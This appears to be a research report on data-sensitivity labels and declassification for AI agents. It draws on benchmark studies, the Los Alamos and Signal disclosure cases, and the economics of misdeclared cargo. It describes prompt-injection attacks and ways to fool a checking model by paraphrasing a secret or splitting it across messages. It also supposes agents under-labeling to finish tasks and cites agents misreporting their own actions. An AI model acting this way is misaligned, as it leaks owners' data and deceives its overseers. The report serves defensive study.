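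In Girrens and Wang's test, label checks often stopped ordinary work. Their agent, using gpt-5.4-nano, a small 2026 model, completed 53.0% of AgentDojo tasks with the checks off and 29.0% with them on. With the checks on, the software rejected the agent's plan in about 53% of runs, usually because the plan passed untrusted output to a tool that required trusted input. The checks only reduced the attack success rate from 0.4% to zero, because making a complete plan in advance had already stopped almost all attacks.

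With strong recent models, label checks have even fewer of these attacks left to stop. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) tested Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 5 on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. All four resisted all 105 attacks without any label checks. They then simulated a successful attack by forcing part of the agent to carry out the planted instructions. Without label checks, 16% to 42% of these simulated attacks achieved their goal, depending on the model. With the checks, none of the 735 attempts per model did, but task completion fell from 67–76% to 40–48%.

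That forced test is the better guide to what labels offer a company, because a model that resists known attacks can still fail against a new one, and the checks limit the damage when it does. Zhou and colleagues' system, ELBA, also completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies on, partly because it lets an isolated agent keep using any tools its label permits.

### How many approvals the checks save

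Kolluri and colleagues argue that most of these comparisons are unfair to label checks. An unprotected agent in real use would ask a person to approve its consequential actions, but the benchmarks count it as if it worked alone. An agent with labels needs approval only when it can't show that an action complies with the policy. They therefore counted approvals as well as completed tasks on AgentDojo. With GPT-5, the averages over five runs were:

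| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Tasks completed with approvals | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Running label only | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

PRUDENTIA extends FIDES by giving the model the labels and policies, so the model can plan around them, and by requiring it to justify opening a variable. Working alone, PRUDENTIA completed as many tasks as the ordinary agent did with a person approving its actions. With GPT-4o, it cost an average of 3.9 US cents per office task, compared with 1.0 cent for an agent using only the running label.

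PRUDENTIA can also ask a person to endorse a piece of untrusted data instead of approving each action that follows from it. In the researchers' example, endorsing an emailed list of ten tasks replaces ten separate approvals. But the person must then judge the whole email at once, including any instruction hidden in it. The researchers assume that people will approve harmless actions and stop attacks. Anthropic's study of approval prompts gives little reason to rely on that assumption, although cutting the requests from about fifty to seven may help.

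Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox for agents that run shell commands. The sandbox restricts the files and websites a command can reach. Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on 17 office-style tasks and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, but task completion fell by 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points, respectively. The sandbox here had to request approval for every action it couldn't guarantee to be safe. Most of the programs that Yao and colleagues examined request approval far less often, so Flowsh would save their users fewer approvals and mainly improve security.

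### What one wrong label does

These guarantees depend on the original labels. Tracking ensures that the email's label follows from the labels on the draft, the web page and the price list, but it can't detect a wrong label on the price list. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the labels and the software that combines and enforces them among the components that must be correct for the system to be secure. Girrens and Wang likewise assume that policies are correct, and warn that an incorrect policy can allow unsafe flows.

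The benchmark results build in this assumption. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues added them, marking a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This is a sensible way to test the tracking, but the labels already reflected where every attack would come from. A law firm that labels its data before an attack doesn't have that information. For confidentiality, the researchers treated an email's sender and recipients as its only readers, though they note that people may have shared the email more widely.

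Suppose someone at the manufacturer marks the price list as readable by everyone, perhaps because it was saved in the same folder as the public catalog. The intersection of the three reader lists is now the manager, the law firm and the supplier. If the company requires only one of the two policies to allow the email, it goes out with the ceiling price in it. If the company requires both, the email is still held back because of the untrusted web page, but the manager would see an approval request with a warning about the web page and no mention of the price. Without the web page, both checks pass, nobody is asked to approve the email, and the log would show it as correctly labeled and sent to a permitted reader.

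The error also persists after the email, because Flowsh and SPA store labels with saved results even when the labels are wrong. If the agent saves its notes on the price list on Monday, it can quote them to the supplier on Tuesday without opening the list again.

Labels that are too strict spread more easily than labels that are too loose. If the price list wrongly excludes the law firm, every result based on it excludes the law firm too, and the lawyers will soon complain. If the list wrongly includes the supplier, the mistake has no effect as long as some other input excludes the supplier. It may stay hidden through months of ordinary use, until the agent writes something based only on the price list and material the supplier is allowed to see. A company would have to test each source separately to find such errors, since tests of complete tasks can miss them.

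The software that combines labels can also be wrong. *The LLMbda Calculus (2026)*, which gives agents a formal model with a verified interpreter, reports gaps in CaMeL's tracking. A company can fix such an error once in the software, but every new document is another chance to assign the wrong label.

### When another organization does the tracking

In nearly all of these tests, one operator controlled the agent, the labels and the policies. Kolluri and colleagues also assume that the tools are trustworthy and that only the data might be malicious. The contract agent runs at the law firm, so the manufacturer can't rely on either condition.

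The manufacturer's software can apply the permitted-flow check when it sends the price list to the law firm, and the check passes because the law firm is on the list of readers. After that, the manufacturer relies on the law firm's software to honor the label. If the contract agent drops the label, combines it incorrectly or passes the list to a translation agent, the manufacturer's tracking will not detect this. Kim and colleagues designed Flowsh to check network requests before they leave because nobody can take information back from a remote server.

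The position paper's account of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows how an indirect route can defeat a boundary even within one company. OpenAI had blocked its test agents from connecting directly to the internet, but they could still use a shared service for downloading software packages, and they got it to make outside requests for them. A law firm's subcontractors, backup systems and email provider could all be such routes, and the manufacturer may not know they exist.

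Results are also hard to label. Under Girrens and Wang's rule, a tool's output gets the combined label of its inputs and a baseline, which the person who installs the tool sets to cover whatever it adds from its own sources. The contract agent's baseline would have to cover the law firm's other files, which may include work for the rival supplier, and the manufacturer has no way to list those files. If the law firm returns its own label, the manufacturer can use it to add restrictions but not to lift them, as with any label from an outside server.

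The law firm has the reverse problem. FIDES labels user messages trusted and public by default, so the purchasing agent's request would get that label too. If the purchasing agent included the ceiling price in its request, the contract agent's running label would still allow everyone to read it. The law firm would need to label requests from other companies by sender and content.

The manufacturer can avoid some of this by sending less. If the contract agent can amend the delivery clause without the price list, the manufacturer can leave the list out so that the law firm's software can't leak it. The manufacturer can also ask the contract agent to return the finished email instead of sending it, so that the final check runs on the manufacturer's own software.

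If the contract agent does need the price list, that check will block the email. The manufacturer's software has to assume that the text may draw on everything the law firm received, so it will work out that only the manager and the law firm may read it. The email may contain nothing more sensitive than a new delivery date, but the supplier can't have it until someone with authority over the price list reads it and approves its release.

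## Lowering a label: two cases and the rules proposed for it

Someone has to lower the label on the contract agent's email before the supplier can read it. Security researchers use the government's term, declassification, for an authorized decision to lower or remove a data label. A bad decision here can expose data that every earlier step protected correctly. Two disputed disclosures of US defense information, one in the 1990s and one in 2025, depended on such a decision.

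### Los Alamos: a marking the user could change

Los Alamos National Laboratory designs nuclear weapons. In the 1990s it divided its computers into four partitions, each named after a color. People without a security clearance could do unclassified work on the green, or open, partition. Only people with a Q clearance, which covers Top Secret information and nuclear weapons data, could use the red, or secure, partition. According to the 1999 *Indictment* of Wen Ho Lee in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, every file in the lab's archive, the Common File System, had a color and a classification level, and nobody on the green partition could open a red file.

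Scientists sometimes had a legitimate reason to move a file from red to green, such as when they had run unclassified data on a red machine and wanted the results back on the open network. The system allowed this only from a red machine, and only after a Q-cleared user had marked the file unclassified. That user was responsible for verifying that the file contained nothing classified, and the software checked only the marking.

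Lee was a scientist in the division that designed thermonuclear weapons. The indictment alleges that in 1993 and 1994 he collected classified files into archives on the red partition, marked the archives unclassified and moved them to his own directories on the green one. He then usually deleted the falsely marked red copies. In some cases, he allegedly moved the files first and assembled the archive afterward. The indictment lists 19 archives, 15 of them Secret and four Confidential. They included programs that simulate nuclear explosions and input files with the exact dimensions of weapons.

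Each archive had one marking for everything in it, and some contained mostly harmless material. One held 55 files, 42 of them unclassified. A reviewer who opened three of the 55 files at random would have found nothing classified about 44% of the time.

Having the lab's scientists read the file names would have been a better check. The Attorney General's Review Team's *Final Report on the Handling of the Los Alamos National Laboratory Investigation* (2000) cites an FBI agent who said that the scientists would have recognized the files as classified from their names alone. Logs of the transfers existed by 1994, but investigators did not search Lee's computer until March 1999. In the meantime, anyone with his user number and password could have downloaded the archives over the internet. Prosecutors also accused Lee of copying classified files onto ten portable tapes, seven of which investigators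 never found.

Lee said that he had destroyed the missing data and acted strictly in the line of scientific duty. His lawyers also disputed how secret the files had been. Broad (2000) reported in the New York Times article *Files in Question in Los Alamos Case Were Reclassified* that the files were not marked Secret or Confidential when Lee copied them. They were designated "protect as restricted data", or PARD, which ranked fifth on the lab's nine-level scale. Officials gave them the higher classifications in 1999, after the lab had fired him. The defense called the indictment deceptive for not mentioning this, and argued that any critical information was buried in a mass of harmless data.

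The lab used PARD for computer output when there was so much of it, with so few potential secrets, that nobody could readily tell whether it was classified. Scientists could leave PARD printouts on their desks overnight, which they couldn't do with Secret documents. But the law still prohibited moving the data to an unsecured computer, and both sides agreed that the files contained nuclear secrets. The late reclassification therefore weakens the claim that Lee knowingly took material marked as the lab's most valuable, but it doesn't show that the files belonged on the open network.

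The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a report on suspected Chinese acquisition of nuclear secrets, describes the information as "not classified at the time". Broad's account is more precise, because PARD material counted as classified even though nobody had assigned it a classification level.

Prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts but never with espionage. He spent nine months in jail without bail. On September 13, 2000, he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling national defense information, and the judge apologized to him. Because the case ended in a plea, no jury decided whether he had falsely marked the 19 archives.

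### The Signal messages: valid authority and a risky disclosure

On the evening of March 14, 2025, the commander of US forces in the Middle East emailed Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth the details of air strikes planned for the next day against Houthi forces in Yemen. The email was marked SECRET//NOFORN, which means it was secret and foreign nationals could not receive it. At 11:44 the next morning, Hegseth used his personal phone to post operational details, including launch and strike times, in a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. The chat's 19 members included the editor of The Atlantic, whom the national security adviser had added by mistake. The first strikes began about two hours after Hegseth's message.

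The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2025) found that some of the information in the chat matched the email. It also found that the commander's staff had classified the email correctly but had not marked the classification of each paragraph, which the rules require.

Hegseth declined an interview but sent a written statement in July. He wrote that he had taken "non-specific general details" that were either unclassified or safe to declassify, and made an "unclassified summary" for the group. As head of the department, he held original classification authority, and the inspector general accepted that he could determine the classification of any Defense Department information he communicated.

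Department rules nevertheless prohibited him from using a personal device for official business or an unapproved app for nonpublic information, and the inspector general found that he had done both. He had also failed to preserve the messages as official records, and the app had automatically deleted some of them. The inspector general concluded that his actions "created a risk to operational security". If the Houthis had received the message, they might have moved their forces or countered the aircraft, endangering the pilots, but none of this happened.

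The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called the review a "TOTAL exoneration" that proved nobody had shared classified information. The White House added that operational security had not been compromised. FactCheck.org's *Pentagon Inspector General Report Not ‘Total Exoneration’ for Hegseth* compares these replies with the review's findings on risk, devices and records. The review supports Hegseth on his authority to declassify, but it also addressed other questions.

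Hegseth argued that the details covered only actions that any observer in the area would see, and that officials would discuss the strikes with the media within hours. That is a reasonable argument for releasing the details after the strikes, but at 11:44 the aircraft had not taken off. A label that expired when the first bombs fell would have allowed the interviews but not the message.

### What each system could check

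Rules for declassification can limit who releases information, what they release, where the release happens and when. At Los Alamos, the rules covered who and where, since the user needed a Q clearance and a red machine. Nothing in the software checked what the file contained, so a false declaration also worked. The lab also let everyone with access to the secure partition lower a marking, although permission to read a secret doesn't normally include permission to release it.

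In the Signal case, the problems were the device, the app, the timing and an unverified list of recipients. The user's authority was valid, so checking it would not have prevented the disclosure. A lower label doesn't make every channel suitable, and the department's rules restricted nonpublic information even if it was unclassified.

Similar failures could affect the manufacturer. If the purchasing manager can change the price list's label to "public" from a menu, the software will let the contract agent send the list to the supplier. Preventing this requires a check that doesn't depend on the manager's word. If the finance director, who does have authority over the price list, releases part of it to the law firm, the agent could still send that part to an old mailing list that includes someone at the supplier. To prevent that, the software must check the recipients and the channel even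 after the label has been lowered.

### Each owner relaxes only its own restriction

The manufacturer and the rival supplier have no common superior who could settle a classification. *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (Myers and Liskov, 2000) describes a label designed for people who must share data without trusting each other or a common authority. Each label is a set of restrictions, each with an owner and a list of permitted readers. Software must obey all of them, so a person can read the data only if every owner permits it.

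Suppose the contract agent writes a comparison of the manufacturer's ceiling price and the rival's quotation. Its label might be:

{manufacturer: manager, finance director, law firm; rival: manager, law firm}

The supplier in the negotiation asks for a copy. An owner can add readers to its own restriction or remove the restriction entirely, as *Secure Information Flow Connections* (2020) explains, but it can't change anyone else's. The table follows the label through three changes:

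| Change | Manufacturer permits | Rival permits | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Manager, finance director, law firm | Manager, law firm | Manager, law firm |
| Manufacturer adds the supplier | Manager, finance director, law firm, supplier | Manager, law firm | Manager, law firm |
| Manufacturer removes its restriction | Everyone | Manager, law firm | Manager, law firm |
| Rival adds the supplier | Everyone | Manager, law firm, supplier | Manager, law firm, supplier |

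The manufacturer can release its own secret but not the rival's. This protects the rival even though the rival takes no part in the exchange between the two agents. However, someone at the manufacturer has to enter the rival's restriction, probably by copying it from the confidentiality agreement. If nobody does, the manufacturer's permission is enough to release the rival's secret too.

Myers and Liskov give the example of Bob, a taxpayer who uses a tax program that draws on its maker's secret database. The finished form depends on both Bob's income and the database, so Bob can't have it until the maker agrees to release it. The maker might agree because one form reveals little about the database. Bob could learn more by submitting many slightly different forms, so Myers and Liskov suggest charging more per form than what he could learn is worth. A manufacturer whose agent answers repeated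 offers from a supplier faces the same problem but can't charge for each reply.

Software also needs a way to act for an owner. In the basic model, anyone who can act for an owner has all of that owner's powers, including the power to declassify. Myers and Liskov suggest separating the right to read on an owner's behalf from the right to declassify. The manufacturer could then let its purchasing agent read the price list but not release it. Los Alamos did not separate these two rights.

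Myers and Liskov assume that a trusted computer enforces everyone's restrictions. The manufacturer can't guarantee this once its price list is on the law firm's servers.

### Keeping outsiders from steering a release

Even if only the right person can declassify, an attacker may be able to influence what that person releases. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, describe a property that rules this out. A system has robust declassification if an attacker can affect neither what information the system releases nor whether it releases any. Someone who tampers with the system then learns no more than someone who only watches it. They give a one-line program as an example:

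if x then y := declassify(z)

Here z is secret, and anyone can read x and y. If x is true, the program copies z into y. An attacker who can change x controls whether the program releases the secret. An attacker who can change z can have another secret copied into it, and the program will release that one instead.

Both attacks could work on the contract agent. Suppose the manager has approved the release of a file called "revised terms" once the supplier accepts the delivery date. The supplier could change x by claiming to accept the date just to get the file. Or it could change z by hiding an instruction in an attachment that makes the agent paste the price list into "revised terms" before sending it. In the second case, the manager approved the file but not its new contents.

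Whether a release is robust depends on whom the designer counts as an attacker. Myers and colleagues note that the attacker may be an ordinary user. At Los Alamos, the marking played the role of x, and the cleared user controlled it. The procedure was robust if the lab trusted every cleared user, but not if it wanted protection against a dishonest one. Because robustness protects against manipulation but not against bad judgment by someone the system trusts, the Signal disclosure would probably pass the test too. There is no sign that an outsider influenced what Hegseth sent.

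Strict robustness would also prevent a lot of ordinary business. If the supplier asks for a delivery date, any answer depends on the supplier's request. Myers and colleagues therefore allow selected untrusted data to be endorsed, as in PRUDENTIA, so outsiders have limited influence over what the system releases. The manager could endorse the request for a date without endorsing the rest of the message.

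Flowsh applies a version of this rule to network requests, which must satisfy either the permitted-flow or the trusted-action policy. Kim and colleagues ran 17 office tasks three times each, with and without someone to approve exceptions:

| Data the task needed | Completed with an approver | Completed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted and public | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Trusted and confidential | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
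| Untrusted and public | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Untrusted and confidential | 21 of 27 | 6 of 27 |

Problems arose only when untrusted and confidential data were combined, and the contract agent combines them whenever it reads the supplier's messages alongside the price list. The simulated approver in the test never made a mistake, so a busy manager would probably do worse than the results in the middle column.

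### A separate model that checks the text

Because people are slow and tire of approving things, several designs give the decision to a language model. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system for personal assistants that hold private records. The data owner or an automated process first registers each sensitive record with its owner and permitted readers. Ordinary code then intercepts everything the assistant tries to send or share. It lets messages through to people the owner trusts and blocks messages to people the owner has listed as untrusted. For anyone else, a second model checks the message if the assistant has had access to records the recipient is not permitted to see.

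That model receives only the protected records and the proposed text, not the conversation in which the outsider explains why the request is harmless. It returns one word, SAFE or BLOCKED, and SAFE is supposed to mean that the text reveals nothing from any protected record. The checker can therefore correct labels that have become too strict, but the agent has to ask the data owner for consent to disclose a real secret. In the contract example, the checker could clear an email that contains only a delivery date, but releasing the ceiling price would still require the manufacturer's permission.

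Shim and colleagues tested FlowSeal against requests that don't look like requests for information. In one, an outsider asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared document. In another, the outsider sends a list of true and false statements and asks the agent to delete the false ones, which reveals the true ones. A supplier could do the same by sending three possible ceiling prices and asking the contract agent to remove the outdated ones. An agent instructed to check identity and consent leaked 52.2% of the sensitive items through the shared document and 75.6% through the list. With FlowSeal, the figures fell to 0.5% and 2.3%.

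Replacing the checker with a fixed answer shows how much depends on it. The leak rates here are for the shared-document attack:

| Checker's answer | Sensitive items leaked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Its own judgment | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The 1.3% is probably noise or a scoring error, since a checker that blocks everything should leak no more than one that doesn't. The zero beside it is partly a result of the test's design, in which every recipient was unknown and the data owners ignored requests for consent. A real company would approve some of those requests.

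Shim and colleagues prove that no protected record can reach an unauthorized recipient unless the checker wrongly answers SAFE. That error causes a leak, and it happens most often when the text paraphrases the secret. An attacker could also spread one fact across several messages that each look harmless. The checker can compare the text only with registered records. In one failed test, the agent disclosed a health detail that nobody had registered, much as it would disclose a rival's price that nobody had labeled.

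A wrong BLOCKED is less serious but still causes problems. The checker sometimes stops a message that only mentions a protected record by name. The agent then rewrites the message and tries again, and the checker may wrongly clear the new version. In one run, the checker cleared a vague rewrite when the agent submitted it for review, then blocked the agent's attempt to post it. FlowSeal also reduced legitimate sharing. In a test where the owner would consent if asked, the agent shared 32.7% of the records it should have, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% under four other defenses, mainly because the agent asked for consent less often.

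Most of these tests used DeepSeek-V3.2, which the researchers chose partly for its low price, and a stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes. It would still be making a judgment, and other 2026 designs differ on whether a model's judgment should be enough to authorize a release. *GIF* (2026), which estimates how much each part of an agent's input influenced its output, also tests a model that returns "Allow" or "Deny". In *SafeFlow* (2026), a model can point to evidence but can't authorize a release by itself. *Agent libOS* (2026) lets a model veto a release or refer it to someone else, but not approve one. Under that rule, a model that makes a mistake can delay the contract agent's email but can't send the price list to the supplier.

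A model can also do the reading while ordinary code makes the decision. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), a model may propose a value such as a time interval or a file path, and trusted code checks it against a policy before releasing it for one specific field. The contract agent could use this to send a delivery date, because code can verify that "14 March" is a date within the agreed range. A sentence explaining why the date changed would stay restricted. For negotiations mostly about dates and quantities, this is safer than asking a model whether a whole email is harmless, but it can't handle a new clause.

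### Raising freely, lowering by authority

In many of these designs, anyone may raise a label, but only an authorized party may lower it. *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions* (2012) builds this rule into its labels. Data may gain secrecy restrictions as it moves but can't lose them, and sending it to a public network requires permission from the people named in the label. The label is a logical formula, so it can require consent from both the manufacturer and the rival, or from either the manager or the finance director.

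The contract agent can raise a label without first proving that the higher label is correct because, as with labels from an unfamiliar server, a mistaken restriction usually does less harm than a mistaken release.

The drawback is that labels rise and rarely fall. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates this in groups of agents that pass work to one another. In the simulation, certain tool calls introduce sensitive data, agents remember everything they receive, and nobody can lower a label. The paper compares ways of connecting the agents by the share of tool calls that introduce sensitive data or run under a high label.

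The worst arrangement routed everything through a central coordinator, which picked up each label it passed along and spread it to the other agents. With five working agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, the share of calls under a high label was about 5 percentage points higher than with direct connections. A ring of agents added about 3 points. Spreading the work over more agents helped, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. But connecting 20 agents directly to one another takes 190 links, compared with 10 for five agents, and someone has to monitor them all.

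The simulation didn't include a language model, and a policy wouldn't necessarily block every call made under a high label, so the figures don't predict how much work a company would lose. The general finding that labels kept spreading even with the best connections is more useful. Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems need some form of declassification.

Raising a label can also lock out the data's owner. In Myers and Liskov's model, if the contract agent adds a restriction in the law firm's name to its summary of the draft, only the law firm can remove that restriction. If the agent mistakenly leaves the purchasing manager off the list of readers, the manager can't read a summary of the manufacturer's own contract until someone at the law firm corrects the list. Letting parties raise labels freely therefore works best if whoever raises one has to respond quickly to objections.

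Declassifying a single message weakens overall protection less than lowering the label on its source. *Agent libOS* allows a release to be used only once and ties it to the sender, the recipient, the exact contents and the versions of the sources they came from. If the finance director approved the contract agent's email this way, the price list would keep its label and the supplier would receive only the approved text. If the agent changed one word before sending the email, it would need a new approval.

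## Why a system may label too low

If the manufacturer had given its price list a lower label from the start, it wouldn't have had to find someone to approve the email and wait for their answer, and the contract agent would have been less likely to refuse the work. A low label can also save money, since data marked "public" doesn't need an isolated server or a lawyer's review.

Developers face the same trade-off when they build agents. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) examines how developers handle the risks of AI agents. Seven of its 35 participants made users confirm, approve or revise an agent's actions. Controls like this limited what the agents could do, made them less flexible or added work for people. An accurate high label triggers such controls, so whoever sets the label has a reason to choose a lower one.

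### Error, instruction and habit

An agent may label a request too low for at least three reasons. It can make a mistake. Its operator, the company that runs it, can instruct it to keep labels low. Or developers may have rewarded it during training for finishing tasks, which could teach it to choose labels that let tasks finish.

Error is the best-supported explanation. In Baek and colleagues' ordinary office tasks, some agents mishandled data and gave inaccurate accounts of what they had done. An agent that misdescribes its own actions will mislabel some of them even without a motive to do so. Models also judge their own actions leniently, which makes low ratings more likely.

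No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested an agent whose operator told it to under-label requests to another company. But Tang and colleagues found that adding safety guidelines to the prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safe rate from 18.3% to 55.2%, and that of Llama 3.1 70B, a weaker model, from 4.9% to 16.5%. An operator's instructions could probably also make an agent less careful, though the researchers didn't test that. Even an instruction that doesn't mention labels, such as "Avoid unnecessary approvals", might lead an agent to label too low.

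An agent can learn to label too low without being told to. Suppose a developer trains the purchasing agent on thousands of simulated jobs and rewards it for each one it completes. When the agent labels a draft "confidential", some jobs stall while they wait for approval, and the agent gets no reward for them. Those jobs finish if it labels the draft "public", so training reinforces the low label, although nobody intended it. Tomašev and colleagues discuss the general problem of developers rewarding something other than what they want. They think most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but expect that to change as agents act for many different people and companies.

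*AURA-Eval* offers the closest evidence of such a habit. The test stops a recorded task just before a risky decision and prompts a model for its next step. Frontier models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases when a safe way to fulfill the request existed, and in 27% to 40% when none did. Agents that learned to finish the job would likely behave this way, but the test doesn't show that training caused the difference. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) raises the possibility that caution instead survives later training for helpfulness. Nobody appears to have trained an agent to complete tasks and then measured whether its sensitivity labels fell.

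### When a low label pays

An operator that decides deliberately can compare what a low label saves with what it might cost. Under-labeling pays when

S > a × P + b × E

Here S is the saving per request, a is the probability that an audit catches the wrong label, and P is the penalty. E is the expected harm from the low label, and b is the share of that harm the labeler bears.

Suppose a low label saves the labeler $2 per request but creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of $500,000 in harm. The expected harm is $50, of which the labeler bears 2%, or $1. The labeler therefore gains $1 per request by labeling low, before any penalty. If audits check 1% of requests, the penalty must exceed $100 to deter low labels.

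Without any penalty, the labeler would save $20,000 over 10,000 requests and could expect one harmful incident, for which it would pay $10,000. It would gain $10,000 overall, while others would lose $490,000.

The necessary penalty depends heavily on the other numbers:

| Change to the example | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| None | Over $100 |
| Audits check 0.1% of requests | Over $1,000 |
| Audits miss half of the wrong labels | Over $200 |
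| The labeler bears none of the harm | Over $200 |
| The executing system refuses high-label work, so a low label saves $20 | Over $1,900 |
| The labeler bears 5% of the harm | None |

This calculation assumes that the operator can pay the penalty and that it weighs a rare disaster by its average cost. It also assumes that labeling too low is a choice, but an agent may do so because it misreads a document. A fine won't make the agent read better, although it may persuade the operator to test the agent more carefully.

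### Labels that nobody can check

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender gives up nothing to send it and the recipient can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that when the two sides want different things, the sender in effect reveals only a range that contains the truth. In the paper's model, messages can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer.

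To adapt the simplest version of the model to labels, let a task's true sensitivity be anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The contract agent wants safeguards that match the true value. The purchasing agent wants safeguards lower by a fixed amount d, because they slow its work. If the contract agent believed exact numbers, the purchasing agent would report d less than the truth. The contract agent would learn to add d back, the purchasing agent would go lower still, and the exact numbers would no longer be informative.

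A few broad labels can still be informative. With N labels, each range is 4d wider than the next one up, and N labels can work only if 2dN(N − 1) is less than 1. If d is 0.12, at most two labels work: "low" for anything up to 0.74 and "high" for the rest. The contract agent responds to each with safeguards for the middle of its range, 0.37 or 0.87. A sender whose task is at 0.74 would like safeguards of 0.62, which is equally far from those two levels, so senders on either side of the boundary don't gain by lying. But a task at 0.70 gets safeguards designed for 0.37. If d is 0.25 or more, no label can be informative, and the contract agent should ignore whatever label it receives.

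Language models don't behave this way, at least not yet. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) made eight models the sender, told them the true value, their bias and the payoff rule, and collected 39,569 messages. In this version the sender wanted a higher number, not a lower one. The models mostly stated the true value plus their bias. On a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (full revelation), their messages averaged between 0.82 and 0.96, depending on the size of the bias, while the theory predicts 0.18 to 0.53. These averages exclude one model that often broke the required format. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff rather than to be honest made almost no difference.

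A recipient who knew the bias could subtract it, so labels from current models may be more useful than the theory suggests. However, the researchers could calibrate their decoder on messages whose true value they knew, while the law firm doesn't know how far the manufacturer's preferences differ from its own and rarely learns the right label afterward. The models could also be strategic when shown how. When the reasoning models were told how many ranges the theory allows, they stated a correct one in 20% to 99% of messages.

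*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but can't lie about it. The manufacturer could come closer to verifiable disclosure by letting the law firm look up the draft's label in the manufacturer's document system. The contract agent could then treat a missing record as a warning. Audits fall between the two, because the sender can still lie but may be penalized for it.

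### Evidence from customs

Importers have a similar choice when the tax on a shipment depends on how they describe it. Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, compared Hong Kong's reported exports to China with China's reported imports from Hong Kong. Without evasion or measurement error, the two figures for each product should match. Across 1,663 products in 1998, a tax rate one percentage point higher was associated with a gap about 3% larger.

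Much of the gap seems to come from wrong labels. The gap was larger when similar products had lower taxes, which would make mislabeling more profitable. Once the researchers accounted for the tax on similar products, the effect of a product's own tax rose to between 5% and 8% per percentage point. They found no sign that importers were understating total quantities, which suggests that importers were mislabeling goods. For products fully exempt from tariffs, the estimates implied that a higher rate had no effect.

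China's furniture rates provide a small natural experiment. In 1996 the highest and lowest rates within narrow furniture categories differed by an average of 20 percentage points, and the gap was 64% higher for the most heavily taxed items. In 1997 China adopted uniform furniture rates, so mislabeling furniture no longer saved any tax, and the 64% difference fell to about 3%.

The trade data are noisy because China sometimes counted goods that only passed through Hong Kong as Hong Kong exports. Fisman and Wei argue that such mistakes shouldn't depend on the tax rate, since the same rate applied either way. They also got similar results when they excluded more of the affected products.

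Evasion barely changed with the tax rate when rates were low, but it rose sharply above the median rate of 34%. Fisman and Wei suggest this could be because part of the punishment is fixed, so evasion becomes worthwhile once the tax is high enough. A flat fine for under-labeling could have the same weakness, deterring someone who wants to save $2 but not someone who wants to save a week of legal review.

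### Evidence from dangerous cargo

A shipping declaration is closer to a task-risk label, because the crew uses it to decide where to put a container and how to fight a fire. The insurer Allianz attributes around a quarter of cargo-related incidents to misdeclared cargo, according to *Containership Fire Breaks Out Every 17 Days* (Schuler, 2026). IIMS, a marine surveyors' institute, reports that declaring cargo as dangerous costs more, so some companies describe fireworks as toys or lithium-ion batteries as computer parts.

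The National Cargo Bureau's *A comprehensive holistic approach to enhance safety* (2022) describes how the bureau, a US inspection organization, opened 500 containers from participating shipping lines. It found deficiencies in 55% of them, but these were often badly secured cargo. The closer equivalent of under-labeling is a false or incorrect declaration, which the bureau found for about 6.5% of the containers with dangerous goods.

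The bureau also found deficiencies in 38% of the dangerous-goods containers leaving the US, compared with 7.9% in its 32,387 routine inspections. It takes this as a sign that shippers follow the rules when they expect an inspection, since the 38% includes exporters new to the process. That may be right, but according to FreightWaves, each of the four companies involved had its own method for choosing containers. If they chose suspicious ones, the failure rate would be higher even if inspections deterred nobody.

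Government figures have the same problem. Seven countries inspected 93,079 cargo units in 2025 and found deficiencies in 10.36%. *One in Ten Inspected Cargo Units Found With Safety Deficiencies* (Schuler, 2026) cautions against treating this as a failure rate for world trade. A year earlier, national rates ranged from under 2% in Chile to 55% in the Netherlands. TT Club's *IMO container inspections leave room for improvement* points out that this range may reflect how inspectors chose containers as much as how well shippers complied.

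TT Club, a transport insurer, also notes that inspectors probably rely on documents to find risky containers. A false document can therefore reduce the chance of its own discovery. The simple inequality leaves this out because it treats the audit rate as fixed. If the law firm mainly audits requests marked "confidential", the manufacturer can avoid an audit by marking its draft "public". Audits therefore need to include a random sample of requests with low labels. They can also look for descriptions that don't fit, as shipping lines now do with software that screens bookings. Such software flagged a shipment of "hand tools" that turned out to contain lithium-ion batteries.

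Refusing dangerous work can make labels less accurate. When some shipping lines banned or limited calcium hypochlorite, a chemical linked to several ship fires, shippers began declaring it as bleaching powder or calcium chloride. The National Cargo Bureau concludes that such bans inadvertently encourage misdeclaration. A contract agent that rejects everything marked "highly confidential" would create the same incentive, because a lower label would then prevent a refusal and not just an hour's delay.

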